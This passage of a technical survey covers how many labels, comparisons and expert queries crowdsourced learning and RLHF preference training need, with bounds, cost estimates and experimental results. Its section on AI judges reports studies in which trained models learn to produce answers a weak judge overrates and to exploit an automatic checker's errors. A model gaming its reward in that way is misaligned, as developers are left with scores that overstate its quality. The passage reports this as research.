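| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 50 | 34 |

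The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their error figures measure how often people disagreed. One comparison took between 55% and 147% as long as one rating, far above 4%. A yes-or-no label is probably quicker to give than a numerical rating, which would make comparisons even slower relative to labels.

The gain in accuracy from using comparisons instead of ratings is large for city distances and small for most other tasks. Shah and colleagues also estimated the underlying values from the answers of five people at a time. Comparisons halved the squared error for city distances, but ratings did very slightly better for spelling mistakes. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing.

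None of this measures errors in yes-or-no labels, and people may have a particular difficulty with those. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) describe it with a model of subjective judgements in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*. Two people may agree on how toxic every comment is and still label some differently, because each has a personal threshold for calling a comment toxic. Their comparisons would all agree, so in the crowd model β can be high where α is low.

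In the simulations, comparisons usually gave better classifications than a majority vote of three labels when the task was subjective. The comparison method uses no labels. It scores each item with the Elo system from chess and classifies everything above the average score as positive. This suits the simulations because the true boundary is at the average. If the boundary is anywhere else, the learner still needs some labels.

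### Richer questions take longer

The learning results in *Beyond Labels* come from simulated annotators, but Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also timed real people on Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform. Participants either ranked a list of words from positive to negative and marked where the positive ones ended, or picked the most positive word and labelled it. After exclusions, 63 people remained for ranking and 83 for selection, with lists of two to eight words. The fitted times in seconds, for a list of n words, were

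ranking: 4.41n − 0.32  selection: 4.01 + 0.63n.

| Question | Number needed for 75% accuracy | Seconds each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single label | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Ranking reduces the number of questions by 85% but the time by only 42%. Selection needs more than twice as many questions as ranking but takes slightly less time. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report a time saving of over 57% when the learner chooses the type of question with the most information per second. That type is a ranking of ten words, longer than any list they timed. The time for a single label also seems to be an extrapolation, because it equals the average of the two fitted lines at n = 1.

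The same data suggest that comparisons take less time when workers rank several words at once. Ranking eight words takes about 35 seconds and orders 28 pairs. That is 1.25 seconds per pair, or 29% of the time a label takes. But many of those pairs are redundant, and one careless worker can spoil all 28. A separate question about two words takes about 5.3 seconds, including a label for the chosen word. At the study's average pay of $12.23 an hour, BASELINE's 706,000 labels would cost about $10,500, and 18.8 million comparisons at 5.3 seconds each would cost about $340,000.

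### When the expert should do more of the work

The expert's price also affects whether to use the crowd at all. With 70% of answers correct and early stopping, BASELINE needs 35 crowd answers per label on average, so an expert who charges less than 35 times the crowd's price could label the whole sample for less. The three-phase algorithm lowers this limit to about 23 at ε = 0.01. An expert who charges ten times the crowd's price would therefore cost less than the crowd, if the expert is always right and has time for 4,905 questions. BASELINE's limit rises to 145 when 60% of the crowd's answers are correct and to 580 when 55% are.

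Non-experts can do some tasks that seem to need an expert. Cocos, Masino and colleagues found in *Effectively Crowdsourcing Radiology Report Annotations* that sentences labelled by a crowd trained a classifier as well as sentences labelled by experts.

When reliable workers are a minority, the learner needs both crowd and expert answers. It can use fewer expert answers if it measures the size of each majority more precisely. If its estimates are within t of the true size, it can accept any majority that appears larger than 1 − α + t. Otherwise it asks the expert, whose answer removes at least α − 2t of the pool. For α = 0.2, each expert answer removes at least 10% of the pool when t = 0.05, and at least 15% when t = 0.025.

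Two expert answers with the smaller margin make as much progress as three with the larger one. But halving the margin takes four times as many votes, and the learner repeats the voting after every expert answer. In Phase 0 alone, saving that one expert answer would take more than ten million crowd answers. An expensive expert favors using more crowd votes, but at any realistic price the learner should ask the expert sooner.

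### Close pairs

The crowd model sets the same limit on a reliable worker's errors for every pair, however similar the two instances are. Sorting makes this assumption much harder to meet because it requires many comparisons between similar instances. In a list of 4,905 instances, about half of Quicksort's comparisons are between instances within 49 places of each other, or 1% of the list.

Anagnostopoulos and colleagues tested whether more votes make up for the difficulty of close pairs. On the platform CrowdFlower, they asked people which of two pictures had fewer dots and which of two cars cost more, and collected at least 21 answers for each of 105 pairs of pictures and 154 pairs of cars. They ignored workers who got fewer than 70% of the test questions right. With more votes, the majority became almost always right about pictures whose dot counts differed by less than 10%, but for cars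 whose prices differed by up to 20%, the majority's accuracy stayed at 60% to 70%.

Only 47 pairs of cars were that close in price, so the figures are rough. Still, if people had erred independently, each with a probability clearly below ½, voting would have removed the errors. The plateau suggests that on about a third of the close pairs, most people shared a wrong belief.

Comparisons tend to be harder when the quantities compared are close, but some are hard even when the quantities are far apart. In *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* (2021), Mechanical Turk workers judged which of two pairs of items was closer together. Their average accuracy was above 83% on all four datasets but fell as low as 50% when the two distances were similar. On one dataset, errors almost disappeared once one distance was 1.45 times the other, while on another they were common at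 every distance. *Stability of Ranking-dependent Pair-wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) assumes that experts, too, make larger errors on objects close together in the ranking, but notes that older work on judging loudness and weight suggests a slightly different pattern.

Close pairs also produce cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If people answer each of the three questions about A, B and C correctly with probability q, independently, their answers form a cycle with probability q(1 − q). This is about 5% for q = 0.95 and 24% for q = 0.6. More votes on each question resolve such cycles if q is above ½.

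Cycles that come from differences in taste are harder to remove. If a third of the crowd ranks the items A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but no score f(x) matches the majority preferences, and the crowd model does not apply.

### What close pairs do to the guarantees

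Suppose the learner had to sort 4,905 cars with prices spread evenly between $14,000 and $130,000, the range in the experiment. Neighbouring cars would be about $24 apart, but the crowd was unreliable even at differences of several thousand dollars. The proof for Compare-and-Label requires every majority vote to be right, and no number of votes would achieve that in this case.

The version with an expert does even worse. If honest workers can only guess on a close pair, testing workers against the expert's answer removes about half of the honest ones along with half of the bad ones, so the reliable share does not improve. After ten such tests, about one worker in a thousand is left. The theorem excludes this case by requiring η < β/16, but a real crowd may not meet that condition.

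A weaker guarantee still holds if errors depend on how far apart the items' values are. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues use a threshold model, in which workers usually compare two items correctly if their values differ by more than a threshold τ, and may answer arbitrarily otherwise. Suppose that enough votes have made the comparison correct for every pair whose values differ by more than τ.

If Quicksort puts x before y although f(x) > f(y), their scores differ by at most 2τ. When it compared them directly, the difference is at most τ. Otherwise, some pivot p separated them, so f(x) ≤ f(p) + τ and f(y) ≥ f(p) − τ. Now suppose the binary search ends at a negative instance z with a positive one next to it. A positive instance x placed before z gets the wrong label, but its score is at most f(z) + 2τ, which is at most 2τ because z is negative. The same argument works on the other side. If the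 label votes are correct, every mislabeled instance therefore has a score within 2τ of the boundary.

Mistakes in ordering two clearly positive instances, or two clearly negative ones, therefore do no harm. If a fraction γ of D lies within 2τ of the boundary, the learner can discard the instances around the cut-off and train on the rest. Its error is then of order ε + γ instead of ε.

Whether this is good enough depends on γ, which is close to zero if few instances are near the boundary. For the evenly spread cars, suppose "expensive" means above $50,000 and the crowd cannot judge differences below $10,000. The uncertain band then runs from $30,000 to $70,000 and contains 34% of the cars. An expert could label the cars in that band, but this would take about 1,700 verified queries. That number would grow with the sample, so the learner would no longer be query-efficient.

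Anagnostopoulos and colleagues divide the work in a similar way for the simpler task of finding the best item. If the crowd can't reliably tell 10 of 1,000 items from the best, their algorithm uses at most 40,000 crowd comparisons to reduce the list to no more than 19 candidates, and experts compare only those. The gap in value between the winner and the best item is at most twice the threshold below which experts can't reliably tell two items apart.

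### Waiting, recruiting and using up instances

A learner that bases each question on earlier answers has to wait for them. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues describe crowd algorithms as a series of batches and credit earlier work with measuring time by the number of batches.

BASELINE with a fixed number of votes needs one batch. The three-phase algorithm needs about six in the running example, three of them for FILTER. Quicksort can handle all the pivots at the same level in one batch, but it still needs at least 12 batches for 4,905 instances and typically about twice as many. The binary search needs as many as 13 more. If a batch takes a day, Compare-and-Label takes more than a month. Comparing all 12 million pairs would finish the sorting in one batch, but with 271 votes per pair it would take 3.3 billion answers.

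Methods that need fewer answers can take longer. Merge sort uses fewer comparisons than Quicksort, but each step of a merge depends on the one before, and a standard merge sort of 4,905 instances can require almost 10,000 comparisons one after another. Stopping votes early saves about three-quarters of the answers, but the learner has to wait for each answer, or each small group of answers, before asking for more.

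The three-phase algorithm also uses between 11,000 and 22,000 unlabelled instances at ε = 0.01, compared with BASELINE's 4,905. Emails cost almost nothing to collect, but a medical scan may cost far more than a label. The algorithm saves 286,000 labels, but the extra instances cancel that saving if each one costs more than between 17 and 46 labels, depending on how many it uses.

The last term in the cost formula, for preparing workers, can exceed all the others. Participants in the word study took about 20 minutes in total, but the fitted response times account for only 11 of those minutes. The other nine or so went on instructions and everything else, and in that time a participant could have given over 120 labels. A light load is convenient for each worker, but it makes training expensive because more workers need it. If each worker answered only one question (a load of 1), the three-phase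 algorithm's 420,000 labels would take about 500 hours of answering and 63,000 hours of preparation. With 10,000 workers answering 42 questions each, preparation would fall to 1,500 hours.

Screening adds to this cost. Of the 123 people who started the word study or failed its opening checks, 63 gave usable rankings. *Measuring the Expertise of Workers for Crowdsourcing Applications* (2019) describes two campaigns that kept 51 of 129 workers and 50 of 80. Across the three studies, buyers recruited between 1.6 and 2.5 people for every one whose answers they used.

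### Estimating each worker's accuracy

Many crowdsourcing systems reduce these costs by giving more weight to better workers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews the methods, most of which build on Dawid and Skene's 1979 model. In that model, each worker has a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each answer for each true label. The model assumes that these probabilities are the same for every item with the same true label, and that workers err independently once the true label is fixed.

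The true labels and the tables are unknown at first, so a standard algorithm, expectation–maximization, estimates them in turn. It starts with rough labels, uses them to estimate each worker's accuracy, uses the accuracies to improve the labels, and repeats. If two classes are equally common, the vote of a worker who is right with probability p on both has weight ln(p/(1 − p)), so one worker with 95% accuracy outweighs seven workers with 60% accuracy.

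Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016) proved in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* that the number of workers needed for a labelling error of ε is about log(1/ε) divided by a measure of the crowd's average ability. For an error of 1%, this gives about 53 workers per item if everyone is right 70% of the time. If half the workers are right 90% of the time and the other half guess, the average accuracy is still 70%, but about 18 workers are enough.

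These methods recover the labels of a fixed dataset. Unlike PAC learning, they do not guarantee that a classifier trained on those labels will be accurate on new instances. Some newer methods in the review train the classifier directly from the raw answers, but they also rely on a model of how workers err.

That model excludes the workers who cause the most trouble in the crowd model. A worker who is wrong only near the boundary gets a high weight. Colluding workers agree far more often than independent ones, so the algorithm can overestimate their accuracy and give them more weight than the honest majority. A majority vote is robust to both kinds of worker when 70% of workers are perfect, but it needs many more answers.

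## Counting queries when language models are trained on preferences

Developers of language models also pay people for comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer uses many such choices to train the model. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer usually first fits a reward model, a function r(x, y) that scores answer y to prompt x. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

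Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

Pr[A preferred to B] = e^r(x,A) / (e^r(x,A) + e^r(x,B)).

The probability that people choose A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, people choose A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. The developer fits r by maximum likelihood, finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), applies the same formula to the language model's own probabilities and needs no separate reward model.

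Each choice is a comparison query, and the reward corresponds to the score f(x) in the crowd model. A reliable worker in the crowd model has an error probability below a fixed limit on every pair, but under the Bradley–Terry formula the error probability approaches ½ as the two rewards approach each other. By Hoeffding's inequality, 29 people are enough for a majority vote to be right with probability 0.95 if the rewards differ by 1, but about 2,400 are required for the same guarantee if they differ by 0.1. For this reason, most bounds on the number of comparisons contain the square of a reward difference.

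These errors are also informative. Suppose one model always gives a mediocre answer, and another gives an excellent answer half the time and a terrible one otherwise. If the terrible answer has reward 0 and the excellent one has reward 1, the first model is better on average only if the mediocre answer has a reward above 0.5. Perfect comparisons would reveal the order of the three answers but not whether the mediocre reward is above 0.5. Noisy comparisons do reveal this, because people prefer the excellent answer to the mediocre one 67% of the time if the mediocre reward is 0.3, but only 57% of the time if it is 0.7. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that the best policy (the best rule for choosing what to do) can be impossible to identify from noiseless comparisons. The crowd algorithms keep only the winner of each vote and discard the percentages.

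### Why "acceptable" needs labels

Adding the same constant to every reward does not affect comparisons, as was true of the scores in the crowd model. Wang and colleagues therefore aim to learn the reward only up to a constant. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, the unknown constant can differ for each prompt.

This does no harm when the aim is to choose the better of two answers, but it matters when the answer also has to be good enough. If all the candidate answers to a medical question were dangerous, the least dangerous would still win every comparison. To find out that it is dangerous, someone has to label at least one of the answers as acceptable or unacceptable.

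In the crowd model, about 13 correct labels were enough for 4,905 instances because they were all in one sorted list. If a developer has 1,000 prompts with eight perfectly ranked answers each, every prompt has its own list and its own boundary. A binary search then takes up to four labels per list, or up to 4,000 in total, which is half as many as labelling every answer. With a single sorted list of all 8,000 answers, 13 labels would be enough, but people would have to compare answers to different prompts, such as a poem and tax advice.

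A reward model may still generalize from the labels on some prompts to others, but comparisons within prompts cannot show whether its constants are correct.

### A passive bound and an active one

In a passive setting, the learner receives a fixed set of n comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer. If the comparisons cover all the features, maximum likelihood satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

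average squared error ≤ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n).

The error is in the estimated reward difference, and the average is over the pairs in the data. γ is the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. If rewards differ by at most M, γ = 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)).

To reduce the typical error to ε, the learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²ε²) comparisons. For d = 10, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and M = 1, with the constant set to 1, this is about 34,000. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the number to 3.4 million. Widening the range of rewards to M = 5, with ε still at 0.1, raises it to 29 million.

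A language model can perform poorly even when the estimated rewards are accurate on the collected pairs. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which the policy that picks the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, whatever the value of n. This happens because an answer that appears in only one comparison and happens to win it gets a very high estimated reward, so the policy always chooses it. If a penalty for uncertainty is subtracted from each estimate, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided that the data cover the best policy's answers well. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

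In the active algorithm of Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, the learner sees a new prompt in each round and chooses two answers. It asks a person to compare them only if its earlier comparisons leave the result uncertain. The total number of queries is at most

Õ(d²/Δ²),

where Δ is the smallest difference in reward between the best answer to any prompt and a worse answer to the same prompt. The bound does not grow with the number of rounds, so the learner can eventually handle new prompts without asking anyone.

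| Result | What it guarantees | m_L | m_C | m_V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Zeng, most workers reliable | Classifier error at most ε | log(d/ε) | d/ε | 0 |
| Zeng and Shen, with an expert | Classifier error at most ε | log(d/ε) | d/ε | Bounded |
| Zhu and colleagues, passive | Typical error ε in reward differences on the collected pairs | 0 | d/ε² | 0 |
| Ji and colleagues, active | Bounded total loss over all rounds | 0 | d²/Δ² | 0 |

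The table omits constants and logarithms and treats α, β, γ and δ as fixed. The counts are hard to compare because in the first two rows ε is the share of misclassified instances, and in the third it is an error in reward. The preference results also use no labels or expert, and neither paper divides its count by m(ε, δ).

The active bound, d²/Δ², can be larger than the passive bound, d/ε². With d = 10 and ε = Δ = 0.1, the active bound is 10,000 and the passive bound is 1,000. The active bound also becomes useless if a single prompt has two answers of almost equal quality, even though choosing the worse one would do little harm.

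Wang and colleagues count human answers separately from the training episodes of the reinforcement learning algorithm. Their method compares each new behaviour with one fixed reference, much as the crowd filter compares instances with x⁻ and x⁺. It asks people only when the reward functions that fit the earlier answers disagree about the new behaviour. It repeats each question many times and uses the share of answers favouring each behaviour to estimate the difference in reward. The number of human answers depends on how complex the reward function is and how much error the training algorithm can tolerate, and does not grow with the number of training episodes.

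### Results from 2025 and 2026

The factor 1/γ² makes the older bounds grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the problem to uninformative comparisons. If the learner always compares its new answers with those of a weak model, the new answers nearly always win, and people's choices reveal little about which of them are best. Their algorithm works in stages and uses the model from each stage as the opponent in the next. It needs on the order of

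d · R⁷ · log(N/δ) / ε²

comparisons, where R is the range of rewards and N is the number of candidate reward functions. This is the first bound of its kind that is polynomial in R, but the seventh power is large. R⁷ exceeds e^R until R is about 21, and at a reward difference of 21 people would choose the worse answer less than once in a billion comparisons. Some of the older bounds have larger exponents, so the new one may overtake them earlier.

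*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a different weakness in earlier methods that favour answers with uncertain but possibly high rewards. It proves that these methods can explore inefficiently and proposes asking about the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. Its guarantee covers only a simplified setting without prompts.

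*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) replaces a worst-case bound with one that depends on the particular pairs in the pool. The learner must predict the preferred answer for every pair, with probability at least 1 − δ. It keeps a confidence interval for each reward difference and concentrates on pairs whose interval still contains zero. Even a wide interval is enough to identify the preferred answer if it is entirely positive.

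Zhao and Jun give an example with d unrelated pairs, where all but one have a reward difference of 1 and the last has a small difference s. A standard method that reduces uncertainty evenly needs on the order of d/s² comparisons, while a simple greedy version of their method needs d + 1/s². For d = 10 and s = 0.1, these formulas give 1,000 and 110. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound. When reward differences are bounded, the main term in the guarantee for their more elaborate algorithm is within a constant factor of that bound.

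The choice of pairs also matters for passive learners. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) bounds the share of pairs that a learned reward orders correctly. The bound improves with larger reward differences and with better connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons link different answers. If people only compare short answers with short ones and long answers with long ones, even a large dataset may provide little information about whether a short answer beats a long one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) uses the same two quantities to study datasets in which one answer in each pair is the best of several.

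### A PAC guarantee for acceptable answers

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) give the closest counterpart to the crowd theorems in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*. They leave the language model unchanged and learn to choose among its answers. Each training prompt comes with k answers from the model, each correctly labeled acceptable or unacceptable. For a new prompt, the model again produces k answers, and the learner must pick an acceptable one with probability at least 1 − ε.

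Their learner uses the labels to train a comparator, which predicts the better answer in any pair with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer. For a new prompt, it runs a tournament between all the candidates and returns the one with the most wins. Suppose four of eleven candidates are acceptable and the comparator is right about every mixed pair. Each acceptable answer then wins at least seven times, while each unacceptable one wins at most six times, because it can beat only other unacceptable answers. The returned answer is therefore acceptable even if the comparator makes mistakes or produces cycles among the acceptable answers.

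If the model gives an acceptable answer with probability at least p, the learner needs k ≥ (1/p) · ln(2/ε) candidates. The number of training prompts that suffices is

C · (k²/ε) · (d log²(dk/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where C is a constant and d is the alignment dimension. This is the largest number of answer pairs for which the class of reward functions can make either answer in each pair the only acceptable one, in every combination. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when this dimension is finite.

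With p = ½, d = 10, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, the learner needs 11 candidates per prompt and about 10.5 million training prompts. It needs so many prompts because the tournament has 55 matches and the proof requires all the mixed ones to be right. A better starting model reduces the amount of feedback needed. If the model gives acceptable answers 90% of the time, six candidates per prompt and 2.7 million prompts are enough.

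One of their examples shows that m(ε, δ) can be the wrong measure here. Suppose every medical question has two possible answers: a referral to a doctor, which is always acceptable, and a direct reply, which is acceptable only for some questions. If the questions that allow a direct reply follow no pattern, the VC dimension is infinite and no finite sample is enough to learn which direct replies are acceptable. But the learner can give acceptable answers without any labels by picking the referral whenever it is among the candidates and the direct reply otherwise.

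In the same example, fitting a reward function to the labels and then choosing the answer with the highest reward can fail. A function that fits all the labels may also score bad direct replies to new questions as highly as the referral. Hanneke and colleagues prove this for rewards that are either 0 or 1, and leave open whether graded rewards avoid the problem.

### Does choosing the questions save labels in practice?

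Ji and colleagues tested a practical version of their method on a 7-billion-parameter model and about 62,000 pairs of answers. Their theory does not cover this version, which requests a label only when the model's own rewards for the two answers are close and otherwise trains on the model's prediction as if it were a label.

| Training method | Labels used | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
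| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Active method | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Active method without predicted labels | 38,000 | 58.46 |

The active method beat ordinary DPO with about half the labels. But DPO lost only 0.06 points when it stopped after 35,700 labels, so most of the second half of the labels was unnecessary however the learner chose its questions. The active method's advantage comes entirely from one benchmark, TruthfulQA. On the other five, it averages 0.31 points below full DPO. When the active method did not train on the model's own predicted labels, it scored slightly lower than early-stopped DPO and used more labels, so the gain in this experiment came more from those predictions than from the choice of questions.

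Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a much larger reduction in labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their algorithm, developed at Google DeepMind, updates the reward model and the language model as each batch of choices arrives, and selects comparisons to reduce uncertainty about the reward. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. They extrapolate that with one million labels it would match ordinary RLHF trained on one billion.

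Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using AI judges in place of people. They compared choosing prompts and answer pairs by the model's uncertainty and predicted rewards with choosing pairs at random, using the same number of labels. Active selection did not consistently improve how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original, and it made each training cycle about 20 times as long.

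Active selection did help when training was unstable. With one small model, random selection reduced accuracy on general benchmarks by about 10 to 12 points on average because some runs collapsed, while active selection reduced it by less than half a point. The difference was much smaller with stronger models.

The two studies used different baselines. Oh and colleagues compared two learners that both generate new answers as they improve, so their experiment measures only the effect of how pairs are chosen. Asghari and colleagues compared their algorithm with training on a fixed dataset, so the tenfold saving also includes the benefit of continual updating. Chen and colleagues, like Oh and colleagues, used a baseline that generates new answers, and found a small gain. After three rounds with a reward model as the judge, their method won 73.3% of comparisons on prompts similar to the training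 data, while ordinary DPO won 72.4%.

### AI judges and occasional audits

An AI judge costs much less than a person, but asking the same judge again does not provide a second opinion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using a judge to check each answer against a list of criteria. The weaker of the two judges, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 76% to 82% of criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%.

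With the weaker judge, the model's score from that judge rose sharply, while its score from the panel rose much less and then levelled off. The two scores rose together with the stronger judge, but 15% to 28% of the criteria that judge newly credited during training did not merit credit by the panel's standard. This share did not grow.

Training makes a single judge's errors more harmful because the model learns to produce answers the judge overrates. In the crowd model, by contrast, the distribution D stays the same whatever the learner does.

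The effect of judge errors depends on whether they are random or favour certain answers. If a judge reverses each yes-or-no verdict at random with probability 0.2, every difference in average score shrinks to 60% of its true size, but the best model still gets the highest average score. If the errors all favour long answers, a model can raise its score by writing longer ones. This difference may help explain why *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which also studies judges that check lists of criteria, reaches the opposite conclusion, that training is robust to erroneous rewards.

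Verified queries can help correct a faulty judge. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters using an automatic checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers, and audited some of the checker's verdicts. When every eligible answer was audited, 97.2% of the model's test answers were correct and 1.7% exploited the checker's errors. Auditing only a quarter of the eligible answers reduced the number of audits per run from 293 to 72, but the share of correct answers fell to 95.2% and the share exploiting the checker's errors rose to 4.4%.

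The audits resemble the expert's answers in the crowd model, but the learner uses them differently. If the crowd were a single AI judge, pruning would remove the whole crowd after the first error. The 2026 method instead keeps the judge and uses the audits to correct the training signal. Its experiments show that a few hundred audits or fewer can be enough for a small model on a simple task, but a large model could need a very different number.

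### When people want different things

The crowd model assumes one true score, so a worker whose answer contradicts it must be wrong. But people who compare two responses from a language model may disagree because they value different things. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer brief responses and 40% prefer detailed ones. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives brief responses a reward 0.41 higher than detailed ones, as it would if everyone had the same slight preference for brevity and often chose the other way by chance.

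With more than two answers, the formula may not fit. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone prefers B to C, so a Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C more often than it beats B. But A beats each of them 60% of the time. More comparisons would measure these percentages more precisely, but no reward would match them.

Wang and colleagues also analyse preferences that no reward function can describe. They aim for a von Neumann winner, which is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy. It may be a random mixture of policies, and it always exists, even when the majority's preferences form a cycle. However, it can leave a minority dissatisfied every time.

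Pruning would be harmful here. If the expert prefers brief answers, one verified query removes the 40% of workers who prefer detail. The remaining workers then appear to agree perfectly, which the algorithm would count as a gain in reliability.

Whether it is right to remove these people depends on why the developer asked them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons. If annotators extend the developer's own judgement to more cases, someone who disagrees with the developer has made a mistake, and the developer can act as the expert. If they provide evidence about some fact, an expert must actually know more than they do. If they have the authority to decide how the model should behave, a single expert has no right to overrule them, and the developer needs a fair sample of people more than a reliable one.

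*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* contrasts OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT with a 2022 Anthropic paper. OpenAI filtered workers by agreement, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. The same comparisons could therefore contain many errors by one developer's standard and few by the other's.

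### The case for counting queries, and the case against

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that query complexity matters because people answer the queries, so asking fewer is crucial for limiting the cost. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) adds that reinforcement learning theory had largely overlooked this cost, and studies the trade-off between the number of queries and the quality of the learner's decisions. It is useful to count queries separately from simulated attempts because a training algorithm may need millions of attempts, and Wang and colleagues show that people do not have to judge all of them.

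The survey also notes that many studies test their algorithms with simulated feedback. An algorithm that needs fewer simulated answers may not need fewer answers from people, who hesitate, misunderstand questions and disagree. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that sorting saves comparisons only if the answers are reliable and consistent and arrive before the next question. Developers who collect comparisons in large batches cannot wait for each answer.

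Oh and colleagues provide stronger evidence against relying on the query count. With a weak judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons against their original versions while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. That training would look efficient if it were measured by the number of queries needed to reach a given win rate.

The crowd theorems do not apply to these language-model experiments. The theorems assume a fixed distribution of instances and one correct answer to every question, but RLHF changes the distribution as the model learns. Treating a panel of AI judges as a crowd, or an audit as a verified query, is an analogy. Hanneke and colleagues prove a PAC guarantee for choosing acceptable answers, but they assume correct labels and a fixed language model, so their theorem does not cover unreliable workers. The bounds of Zhu, Ji, Zhao and their colleagues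 allow for noisy answers, but only if the noise follows from a single underlying reward.

Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it. Their theorem gives the number of comparisons needed to order every pair in a pool correctly, but nobody has yet worked out how many of those pairs a developer needs to get right.
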